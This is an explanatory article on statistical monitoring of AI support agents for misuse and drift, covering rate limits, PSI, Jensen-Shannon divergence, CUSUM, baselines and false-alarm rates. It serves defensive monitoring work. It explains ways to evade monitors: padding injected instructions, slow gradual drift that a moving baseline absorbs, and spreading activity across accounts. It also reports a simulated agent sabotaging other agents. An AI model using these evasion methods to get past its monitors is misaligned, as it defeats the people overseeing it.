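Either limit allows far less than the $894,000 the earlier token buckets permit. Both still allow more than the $30,000 the company wants to pay out, because the limits for 200 agents add up. A cap on the fleet's total requires a ledger shared by all the agents.

The percentile is only reliable if the record represents legitimate work. If the record contains no day like the one when the courier lost its parcels, a limit of 12 will block 8 of the 20 refunds each agent needs to issue on such a day, or 1,600 across the fleet. The record may also include misuse. If the employee has been adding 10 refunds a day throughout the 50 days, her 50 agent-days make up half of the top 1% and help raise the limit that should catch her.

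Even with an accurate record, a limit must suit the busiest employees as well as the quietest. A limit of 20 refunds a day does not affect an employee who issues 14, some of them false. A limit of 12 blocks two of her refunds, but she can give up two of the false ones and still take $240 a day.

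## How is a change in a user's activity detected?

An employee's agent can go from 4 refunds a day to 8 without reaching a daily limit of 12. Drift detection can catch the rise because it compares her activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for her or for people like her. Drift is a lasting change from that baseline, so a single busy afternoon is not drift, although a detector may still flag it.

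A log records the user, time, tool and customer account for each tool call. From this log, a program computes a few numbers, called features, for each user and period. It then compares the features with the baseline and raises an alarm if the difference passes a threshold.

### Choosing what to measure

The simplest features are the number of calls to each tool and the mix of tools, meaning each tool's share of all calls. If an agent's reads, emails and refunds all double, the counts change but the mix stays the same.

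Timing can reveal a change, such as refunds issued at three in the morning by an employee who works days. The targets of the calls can too. The employee who sends refunds to her friends pays the same few accounts repeatedly, which is rare in ordinary support work. The virus throttle also used targets, as it counted only connections to new machines.

*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of 12 measures, three of which concern tools. The first compares how often an agent uses each tool in successive periods. The second counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another. The third compares the values the agent passes to each tool, so it could detect refunds that rise gradually from $30 to $90 while their number stays the same.

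A detector that counts calls to specific tools misses any tool that was not in its training data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set of features with this problem, in which a run that uses only new tools looks like a run with no calls. An alternative set of ten features names no tools and includes the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write something. These three measures still work when the company adds a tool.

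More features also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that a detector flags. If a detector checks ten independent features, each with a false-alarm rate of 1% a day, almost 10% of a user's normal days will set off at least one alarm. Among 200 employees behaving normally, about 19 are wrongly flagged each day.

### Whose past to compare with

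A baseline from the user's own history suits people whose work is unusual but steady. An employee on the returns desk may issue 12 refunds every day, and her history shows that this is normal for her. But a new employee has no history, and a long-serving employee's history may already contain misuse.

A baseline from similar users covers the new employee from her first day. It also adjusts to events that affect everyone. When the courier loses a day's parcels, all 200 agents depart from their own histories but still match their colleagues. However, the returns desk looks abnormal every day, and someone who normally issues one refund a day could go to four without standing out. A company can compare each user with both baselines and treat a departure from both as more serious.

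### Comparing the mix of tools

Suppose an employee looks up more records than most, and their agent makes 80 tool calls on a normal day: 64 reads (80%), 12 emails (15%) and 4 refunds (5%). One day the agent again makes 80 calls, but 60% are reads, 20% are emails and 20% are refunds.

The population stability index turns the difference into one number. If *qᵢ* is the baseline share of tool *i* and *pᵢ* is its current share, then:

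PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

Each term is zero if the share is unchanged and positive otherwise, so a rise in one tool cannot cancel a fall in another.

| Tool | Baseline | Current | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.288 | 0.058 |
| Emails | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.288 | 0.014 |
| Refunds | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 | +1.386 | 0.208 |
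| Total | | | | | 0.280 |

Refunds account for about three quarters of the total, even though their share changed by fewer percentage points than the share of reads. The index responds to proportional change, and refunds quadrupled.

Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the index is infinite when a tool appears on only one side of the comparison. This would happen often at the refund company. If each of an agent's 80 daily calls has a 5% chance of being a refund, the agent would make no refunds on about one normal day in 60, so about three of the 200 agents would have an infinite index on a typical day. Engineers often add a small amount to every count to prevent this, but the amount they choose affects the index.

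The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each mix with the average of the two, *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

Any tool in either mix has a positive share in the average, so no ratio has a zero denominator. A term with a share of zero counts as zero. The result lies between 0 and ln 2 (0.693), a bound that *Beyond Entropy* (2026) cites as a reason for using the measure in training language models. The support agent's change of mix gives 0.033. The maximum is a poor guide to what counts as a large change, because it applies only to two mixes with no tools in common.

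*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that uses the square root of this divergence to compare real traffic with the data developers test on. To make the scores easier to read, the system shuffles the test data's shares among the categories and checks how much closer the original arrangement is to real traffic than a random one. Developers can then see whether the two mixes resemble each other more than chance would explain, but not how often an ordinary day would look this different, which they would need to know to set an alarm threshold. The system also lets experts weight some features more heavily than others, and the refund company could similarly weight a change in refunds more heavily than a change in reads.

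### Where the 0.25 mark comes from

An index of 0.28 is above 0.25, the conventional threshold for a substantial change. The convention comes from banking, where analysts use the index to check whether current borrowers still resemble those used to build the bank's credit model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Lewis, who wrote in 1994 that a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use these thresholds without reference to error rates.

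The main problem is that a small sample can differ from its baseline by chance alone. Potgieter and colleagues drew a million samples of each size from an unchanged population with equal categories and counted how often the index reached 0.25.

| Sample size | False triggers with 5 categories | False triggers with 10 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

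They also criticise the 0.25 mark for missing real changes in large samples. With a true index of 0.1 and 500 observations, the measured value almost never reached 0.25. This objection seems weaker, since a large sample should give a value near 0.1, which would warrant at most an investigation under Lewis's scheme.

For larger samples, the index multiplied by the sample size *n* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution if nothing has changed. With three tools, about 5% of normal samples have an index above 5.99/*n*. This threshold is 0.075 for one day's 80 calls, so an index of 0.28 is strong evidence of a change. For a session of 20 calls, the threshold is 0.30, and the same shift in mix would not exceed it. The formula is rough for a sample this small, where only one refund is expected from the baseline.

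The company could also set the threshold by simulation, without the formula. Using du Pisanie and colleagues' method, it would simulate a day by drawing 80 calls at random from the baseline mix, calculate the index, and repeat this many thousands of times. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is the value that only 1% of the simulated days exceed. The same method works for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. However, it treats calls as independent, while real calls come in clusters, such as five reads followed by a refund for the same complaint. Scores from past days that someone has checked would be a better guide if the company has enough of them.

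With very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a group of 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives odds of about 1 in 700 that chance alone would produce such a gap, but no bank would care about the change. Potgieter and colleagues therefore suggest first choosing a tolerable shift, such as five percentage points in any category, and then testing whether the change exceeds it.

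### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A comparison of mixes can easily miss a rise in one uncommon action. If the agent's refunds double from 4 to 8 a day while its reads and emails stay the same, the index is only 0.03. A single day with 8 refunds isn't remarkable either, though 8 every day for a week would be very unusual. If the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate, then with a mean of 4, about 5% of days have 8 refunds or more. Around ten of the 200 agents would therefore reach that count on any ordinary day.

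CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects this by adding up small excesses. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954. Each day, the program adds the day's count *xₜ* to a running sum and subtracts a reference value *k*. If the result is negative, it sets the sum to zero:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − *k*)

It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. The reset to zero prevents a quiet month from lowering the sum so far that a later rise goes undetected.

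Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard reference value for a baseline mean λ₀ and a feared mean λ₁:

*k* = (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀)

They set the feared mean a chosen number of standard deviations above the baseline. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so for a baseline of 4 refunds a day it is 2, and a rise of two standard deviations takes the mean to 8. The reference value is then 4/ln 2 = 5.77, the point at which a mean of 4 and a mean of 8 are equally good explanations. A count of 5 or less is more probable with a mean of 4, and a count of 6 or more with a mean of 8.

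With a threshold of 8, steady counts give these results:

| Refunds every day | Daily change in the sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None, since 5 is below 5.77 | Never |
| 6 | +0.23 | Day 35 |
| 7 | +1.23 | Day 7 |
| 8 | +2.23 | Day 4 |
| 14 | +8.23 | Day 1 |

The employee who adds 10 refunds a day for her friends reaches 14 and sets off the alarm on the first day. If she added only one a day, her count would stay at 5, nothing would accumulate, and she could continue indefinitely.

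Real counts vary from day to day, which makes small thefts a little riskier for her. If her daily count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, a run of high days will push the sum past 8 about once every 77 days. By then she will have taken around $2,300. An investigator will find a few busy days and may well conclude they were chance.

### False alarms and detection delay

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring as choosing when to raise an alarm. The monitor calculates a statistic from all the scores so far and raises the alarm when the statistic first exceeds a threshold. The aim is to keep false alarms under control while minimizing detection delay, which is the time, or the number of actions, between the start of a change and the alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

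A computer can calculate CUSUM's average time between false alarms. One method divides the range from zero to the threshold into small steps, calculates the probability of moving from each step to every other in one day, and then solves for the expected number of days until the sum crosses the threshold. *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts*, by Knoth, documents software that does this for Poisson counts. The exact results for the refund example follow.

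| Threshold | Average time between false alarms for one user | False alarms across 200 users | Alarm at a steady 8 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 days | 2 or 3 a day | Day 2 |
| 8 | 1,440 days | About 1 a week | Day 4 |

Accepting two more days of delay therefore removes about 94% of the false alarms. If the refunds vary around a mean of 8, the average delay at the higher threshold is 4.4 days. The four extra refunds a day cost about $530 in that time.

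*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives formulas in which the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the threshold therefore makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. In the refund example, each extra unit of threshold roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about 0.45 of a day to the delay.

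Every detector has to trade fewer false alarms against a longer delay. For an average of γ days between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is approximately ln γ divided by the information that one day's count provides about whether the change has happened. For means of 4 and 8, that information is 8 ln 2 − 4, or about 1.55. With γ at 1,440, the formula gives a delay of 4.7 days. The actual delay of 4.4 days is slightly shorter because the formula becomes accurate only when the average time between false alarms is very long. The two figures are close enough that the company would gain little from a cleverer way of adding up the same counts. To detect the change much sooner, it would need a more informative feature, such as how many refunds go to the same few accounts.

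Itkin applied these ideas to programs that monitor a language model's text for the start of a false statement. His results show why a delay figure should be reported with the share of missed changes. At an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, his fastest detector took 11.5 tokens to react to the errors it caught, but it caught only 24% of all errors. When he counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delays for his detectors rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

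The estimate of one false alarm a week is also too low for the refund company, because its counts don't follow a Poisson distribution. In its record of 10,000 agent-days, 100 had more than 12 refunds, whereas Poisson counts with a mean of 4 would produce about three such days. A single day with 14 refunds sets off the alarm, so the company might see one or two false alarms every day. It can find a better threshold by simulation. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends generating many sequences of normal data, recording the highest sum in each, and choosing a threshold that only an acceptable share of those sums exceeds. The company could build these sequences from its own past days, keeping runs of busy days together.

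A short baseline adds another error. Heidema and colleagues simulated charts that estimated the normal mean from past data and aimed for an average of at least 150 periods between false alarms. The true average fell below the target in 40% to 60% of cases. With 200 or fewer baseline periods, it also varied widely from one chart to the next. Rare events made the problem worse. An employee who issued no refunds during the baseline period has an estimated mean of zero, so her first refund would set off an alarm. Heidema and colleagues raise the threshold so that a chart meets the target with a chosen probability, which can delay detection. When tested on past reports of travellers with chikungunya, a viral disease, a version that also used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

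### When to fix the baseline and when to update it

A baseline can be fixed, covering one set period such as an employee's first 50 working days, or moving, covering the most recent 50. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two in simulations of five agents that answered questions and learned from one another. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time. The paper's method reduces the agents' responses to a single number at each step and raises an alarm when that number is too many standard deviations from the baseline mean.

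With a baseline fixed at steps 100 to 300, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents kept learning. A moving baseline of the latest 200 steps avoided most of them. The researchers then had one agent begin to sabotage the others at step 400 by replacing its answers with a set phrase, eventually 75% of the time. When the sabotage built up over 10 steps, it showed clearly against the moving baseline. When it built up over 800 steps, the baseline shifted with it and the monitor raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined and stayed low.

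After a sudden lasting change, a moving baseline gradually fills with data from after the change. Once it contains only this newer data, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues show that CUSUM has the same weakness if its reference value comes from a moving baseline, while CUSUM with a fixed baseline accumulates legitimate change and raises false alarms. They suspect that no monitor can adapt to every legitimate change and still catch every slow attacker, but they have not proved it. Their simulated agents answered questions and did not use tools, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often either problem would arise in practice.

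Suppose the dishonest employee adds one false refund a day for 50 working days, then two a day for the next 50, and so on. Her honest refunds stay at 4 a day. Ignoring random variation, CUSUM with a fixed baseline starts to accumulate on day 51, when her daily total reaches 6, and raises the alarm on day 85. By then she has taken $3,600. With a moving 50-day baseline, her daily total is never more than one above the recent average, so the sum stays at zero. After 250 working days, about a year, she has issued 750 false refunds worth $22,500.

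A fixed baseline suits activity that should be stable, when the main worry is slow misuse. When the job changes, someone has to replace the baseline, and should first check that the new activity is legitimate. A moving baseline suits activity that changes too often for a person to approve each change, provided the main worry is sudden misuse.

Leaving a gap between the moving baseline and the present helps detect changes of intermediate speed. *FluBreaks*, which looks for flu outbreaks in search data, compares each week with a seven-week baseline and leaves out the week in between, so the start of an outbreak does not immediately raise the level that counts as normal. If a thief increases their activity slowly over a year, the baseline still rises with it, only slightly later.

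The company could also use a fixed baseline for refunds, whose number should change only when the business does, and a moving baseline for reads, whose number may shift whenever the company updates the agent's model.

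## How often are drift alarms right?

Suppose an AI provider has 100,000 accounts and people are misusing 10 of them. Its drift detector flags 90% of misused accounts and 1% of all other accounts. It therefore flags 9 misused accounts and about 1,000 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is right.

### Why most alarms about rare misuse are false

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If misused accounts make up a share *π* of the total, and the detector has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, then:

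precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When misuse is rare, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If the detector caught all 10 misused accounts instead of nine, it would raise one more true alarm, but there would still be a thousand false ones. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent account in 11,000.

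People often judge a test by its accuracy alone and overlook how rare the event it detects is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless events, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

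At the refund company, CUSUM with a threshold of 8 raises about 35 false alarms a year if the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. If one employee a year starts stealing, about one alarm in 36 is right. The company's real counts might produce one or two false alarms every working day, in which case only one alarm in 250 to 500 is right.

A detector with low precision can still be useful if its alarms are quick to check. If a supervisor can check an employee's recent refunds in ten minutes, 35 false alarms take about six hours a year and 500 take about 83 hours. The employee who adds 10 refunds a day for her friends costs the company $6,000 a month. But the same precision would be intolerable if every alarm suspended someone's account.

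A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose the provider runs another detector, with the same error rates, on the accounts it has flagged. If the two detectors err independently, about 8 misused and 10 innocent accounts remain flagged, and precision rises to 45%. In practice their errors will overlap, since an account with unusual but innocent activity may well set off both. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for responding to signals, instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

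### Tests that contain too many attacks

Published tests tend to overstate how often alarms are right, because their data contain far more attacks than a company is likely to see. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* audits eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The researchers then ran several detectors on synthetic agent sessions and calculated what share of alarms would be correct if attacks were rarer.

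One detector combined counts of calls to each tool with features such as the length of the run. Its AUROC was 0.879, meaning it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time. With its threshold fixed in advance, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. Only 7.6% of its alerts are right if attackers hijack 2% of sessions, and only 0.4% if they hijack 0.1%. A detector that also used the order of the tool calls caught fewer attacks (68%), but 23.8% of its alerts are right at the 2% attack rate.

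Precision also depended on the kind of harmless session. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A precision figure from one company may therefore not apply to another, even if attacks are equally common at both.

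Attackers can also evade a detector by changing what it measures. The length of the text that tools returned was a strong feature in these tests, and an attacker who plants instructions in that text can make it longer. Adding 1,200 characters cut the combined detector's detection rate from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't test whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) report much better figures for a monitor that predicts violations. It rates an agent's risk by the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The researchers used 285 training runs to estimate how likely an agent at each risk level was to reach a violation within the next few steps, with separate estimates for four kinds of task. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations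 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 83% and 99%, and the false-alarm rate between 5% and 27%.

More than half of the test runs contained a violation. If one run in 100 did, about 7.5% of alarms would be right at the same error rates.

The monitor also has access to the type of task, which may be enough to explain its result. In the full set of 357 runs, violations occurred in all the communication tasks, 80% of the data-handling tasks, and only 3% to 4% of the others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor did about as well, so the experiment offers little evidence that following the agent's steps improves much on using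 the task type alone. Some of the violations may also have been harmless, because the labelling rules could not detect whether an email sent after reading sensitive data contained any.

### New tools and new models

A detector can become much less accurate when the company gives its agents new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* simulated this by replacing some or all tool names with an unknown label. When every tool was unknown, the false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the combined detector and from 4.5% to 74% for the detector that read the order of calls. Once about half the calls used unknown tools, neither was better than a simpler detector that ignored tool names.

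Part of this problem is easy to fix. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training, the detector that read the order of calls kept its false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%. Resetting the threshold worked less well. After the researchers reset it using 200 unlabelled sessions from a field of work the detectors had never seen, the combined detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions, and the other detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

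Changing the model can do as much damage as changing the tools. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors on 2,823 episodes, each an attempt by an agent at one task. The main monitor learns from healthy episodes to predict the agent's next step, then uses CUSUM to add up its prediction errors. It tracks steps within an episode rather than a user's activity over days, but it is also hard to decide what counts as normal for it.

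Detection varied greatly with the type of failure, and between the nine sets of episodes that Dubey collected from working agents:

| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same action in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Departing from the goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Receiving malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
| Receiving the wrong document from a tool | 0% to 20% |

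The monitor was better at detecting changes in what an agent did than errors in the information it received. It would probably flag a support agent that repeats a refund, but it might miss one that reads the wrong customer's order and issues a single refund. The figures for departing from the goal apply to abrupt changes. Dubey found that gradual changes evaded every monitor that looked for surprising steps.

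In one test, Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy episodes from Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy episodes. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy episodes, the AUROC was 0.885, so the old baseline had caused the poor results. If the refund company moved all 200 agents to a new model, it might have to collect a new baseline before it could trust its alarms again.

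Dubey had deliberately introduced most of these failures. On 30 episodes with only natural failures, the monitors did no better than chance at ranking failed episodes against healthy ones. They caught one of the three cases in which the agent had made up a figure.

Fixed checks don't need a baseline. One of Dubey's checks uses the results an agent's tools returned to recalculate the total the agent reports. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy episodes, whereas the monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. On 120 later episodes, the check caught 54% of failures, again with no false alarms. The refund company could check that each refund matches an order and does not exceed its price. This would catch many invented refunds, but it would miss false refunds to friends who had placed real orders.

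A language model can also judge an agent's actions without learning a baseline. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* tests one such monitor, AlignmentCheck, which checks whether each action serves the user's request. AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.93 on a second benchmark, where every detector trained on the first did no better than chance. But with an openly available model making the judgements, only 9.6% of its alerts would be right at a 2% attack rate.

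### Sudden, gradual and brief changes in one user's activity

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* describes the experiment that comes closest to drift in a user's activity. It simulates 12 users, each with their own working speed and mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks. A session combines 20 to 30 of these tasks and makes about 51 tool calls. The detector measures how often the agent used each tool in the latest 20 calls, how varied its inputs were, and how the calls were spaced in time. It compares these features with either the user's earlier sessions or the earlier part of the same session.

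The test covered three kinds of change. In a sudden takeover, the session switched partway through to tasks from the user whose mix of tasks was most different. In a gradual change, tasks from that user's mix became more likely as the session went on. In a brief hijacking, the agent followed planted instructions during one or two tasks.

The experiment also included a check that flags any call outside a plan, instead of looking for drift. A language model writes the plan before each task starts, listing the tools and inputs that the user's request should need. The table gives the share of changed or malicious calls that each method caught when it flagged 5% of normal calls.

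| What each call is compared with | Sudden takeover | Gradual change | Brief hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Earlier calls in the same session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| A plan based on the current request | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |

Flagging calls at random would catch 5% in every column. The drift detectors did better, but not by much. Checking calls against the plan was by far the best way to catch a hijacking, because the malicious calls didn't fit what the user had asked for. It was useless against a takeover, because an intruder's own requests produce a plan that allows the intruder's calls. Feeding the results of the plan check into the drift detector cut its detection of takeovers from 24.2% to 19.5%.

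These rates are for single calls, and a takeover gives the detector several chances to catch it. The intruder made about 25 calls in an average session. The detector would flag about six of them, compared with one or two in a normal stretch of the same length. A company could therefore wait for several flags before raising an alarm. However, six flags are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because consecutive windows of 20 calls share 19 calls.

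The experiment gives only a rough idea of what would happen with real employees. Its gradual change took place within one session, not over weeks, and the 12 simulated users had overlapping habits. Months of records would give a detector more evidence about each person, but real work varies more from week to week.

### Soft flags, hard flags and sample sizes

A company can respond less drastically to doubtful alarms than to clear ones. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes two levels of alarm for agents at banks. The monitor converts the written reasoning from an agent's validation runs into vectors (lists of numbers that represent the text) and averages them to form a baseline. It then measures the distance between this baseline and the average for the agent's latest 100 runs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a soft flag and keeps working while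 a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. If the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or a soft flag lasts too long, the agent receives a hard flag and must stop until it passes validation again.

This arrangement depends on setting the threshold correctly, and Narayanan and Nagaraj describe an easy way to get it wrong. Suppose the baseline contains 500 runs. To measure how much normal behaviour varies, an analyst repeatedly splits them into two halves of 250 and measures the distance between the halves. But in use, the monitor compares the 500 baseline runs with 100 new ones, and an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. The typical squared difference between two averages is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. This gives 0.008 for the two halves and 0.012 for the real comparison, so the threshold is about a third too low.

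In their simulations, this mistake gave soft flags to roughly 90% of the normal agents in the highest-risk group, instead of the intended 5%. The effect was so large because random differences largely averaged out across the 128 numbers in each vector. This made the distance nearly the same for every normal agent, so a threshold a third too low was below almost all of their distances. The remedy is to draw random samples of 500 and 100 from the baseline runs, with repeats allowed, and set the threshold from the distances between the samples.

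The refund company could make the same mistake by comparing two halves of a 50-day baseline, then applying the result to single weeks. An average over five working days is much noisier than an average over 25.

With the corrected threshold, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and gave hard flags to all seven that had drifted. This is a weak test, because the data were artificial and the drifted agents were 3.3 to 8.3 times over the threshold. It doesn't show how well the monitor detects small changes, for which a soft flag would be most useful.

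### What it costs to watch individual users

New users are hard to monitor because they have no history. In the least-privilege study, the detector that relied on earlier calls in the same session couldn't score anything before the 20th call. When sessions contained only about 20 calls, it performed close to chance. Comparing a new employee with her colleagues helps, and so does starting her on a lower limit. If the refund company capped new employees at 8 refunds a day, an employee with 4 honest refunds to issue could add at most 4 false ones, worth $120. But she would have to ask for help on some busy days.

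Legitimate changes can set off many alarms at once. If refunds double to 8 a day for everyone in January, CUSUM with a threshold of 8 will flag nearly all 200 employees within two weeks. Comparing each person with her colleagues avoids this, but it would also hide a rise that an attacker caused in every account. The comparison doesn't help when only one employee changes jobs, but if a manager records that she is moving to the returns desk, the company can give her a new baseline from her first day there. Someone other than the employee should approve the change, because otherwise a thief could use it to hide thefts.

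*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector that raised false alarms because it treated automatic messages, such as notices about tool calls, as instructions from a person. A simple filter for these messages cut false alarms by an estimated 80% in the developer's own sessions.

An updating baseline can absorb slow misuse, a danger that Axelsson also describes, so the company can also keep the original baseline and compare long periods with it. An employee with a mean of 4 refunds a day issues about 200 in 50 working days. If she adds one false refund a day, an increase too small for the CUSUM in this example to accumulate, her total rises to 250. With Poisson counts, that is 3.5 standard deviations above normal and hard to explain by chance. By then she has taken $1,500. If the standard deviation of her daily count is 3 instead of 2, her total is only 2.4 standard deviations above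 normal, and about two of 200 honest employees would reach a total that high by chance.

People who do unusual work face more false alarms. An employee who works nights or handles the most difficult complaints may be questioned repeatedly about work she is doing well. Security researchers can have a similar problem with AI models because their legitimate work can resemble an attack. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated systems could mistake such work for misuse and send the requests to a fallback model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but that could include much of a security researcher's work.

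One answer is to let such users show that their work is legitimate. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers people doing high-risk security work a way to keep using its models for that work. Those who join face fewer false alarms, but joining takes effort and makes their accounts more valuable to thieves. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may also temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. An innocent user then loses some working time but may avoid a permanent ban.

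Appeals reveal some mistakes, but they don't measure the false-alarm rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and about 1,700 bans overturned, or about one for every 30 appeals. These bans were for violations of all kinds, not only those found through drift detection. Some innocent users may never appeal, and a reviewer may reject an appeal that deserves to succeed.

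Monitoring agents individually also requires keeping records. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend logging each agent's reasoning, actions, tool results and output on every run, and keeping the log for as long as the bank keeps its other model records, typically seven years. With 200 agents each making 80 calls a day, the refund company would accumulate about 28 million tool-call records in seven years. Because the tool results include customer details, the log would also duplicate much of the customer database and need the same protection.

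Most of the drift detection described here needs only daily counts of reads, emails and refunds, which come to 150,000 numbers a year for the whole company. The company could keep these counts for several years and delete the detailed records after, say, 90 days. An investigator could then check a recent alarm in detail, but might not be able to tell why an employee's refunds began to rise a year ago.

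## What if the activity is spread over many accounts?

A per-user limit applies to each account separately, so someone who controls *m* accounts can take *m* × *L* actions a day under a limit of *L*. With a limit of 12 refunds a day, someone who controls one support agent can make up to 12 refunds, or $360 at the average size, and someone who controls 50 agents can make up to 600, or $18,000. The refund company knows that *m* can't exceed 200, because it issues the accounts itself. An AI provider that lets anyone sign up has no such maximum, so its per-user limit doesn't cap the total.

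Someone can also divide a task among several accounts so that no single account looks unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days. That averages about six requests per account per day, which no practical limit on a single user would stop.

### What a fleet total reveals

Suppose 50 of the 200 support agents go from an average of 4 refunds a day to 6, perhaps because one injected instruction reached them all. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, each agent's standard deviation is 2, so the increase is only one standard deviation. The CUSUM set up for single users would take 35 days to raise an alarm if an agent made exactly 6 refunds every day. Random variation shortens this to about two weeks on average, and a few of the 50 would set off alarms in the first week,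 but each alarm on its own could be explained by chance.

The fleet's total rises from 800 to 900 refunds on the first day. When agents vary independently, their variances add, so the total has a variance of 200 × 4 = 800 and a standard deviation of about 28. A total of 900 is 3.5 standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 days.

More generally, if *m* of *N* agents each add *δ* refunds to a normal mean of *λ*, the total rises by this many standard deviations:

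*z* = *mδ* / √(*Nλ*)

The daily total is better at revealing a small rise in many agents than a large rise in one. The employee who adds 10 refunds a day for her friends raises it by only a third of a standard deviation, though her own CUSUM catches her on the first day. Ten agents that each add two refunds a day are hard to detect with either method. They raise the total by 0.7 standard deviations, and the company would have to add up 18 days of totals before the excess reached three standard deviations.

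### When agents don't vary independently

The figure of 3.5 holds only if the agents' counts are independent, and real counts rarely are. If every pair of agents has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the total is multiplied by 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*. With 200 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 roughly triples the variance.

| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of the total | Size of a rise of 100 |
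|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 3.5 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 94 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.05 between two employees would be almost impossible to notice, yet it would hide the rise completely.

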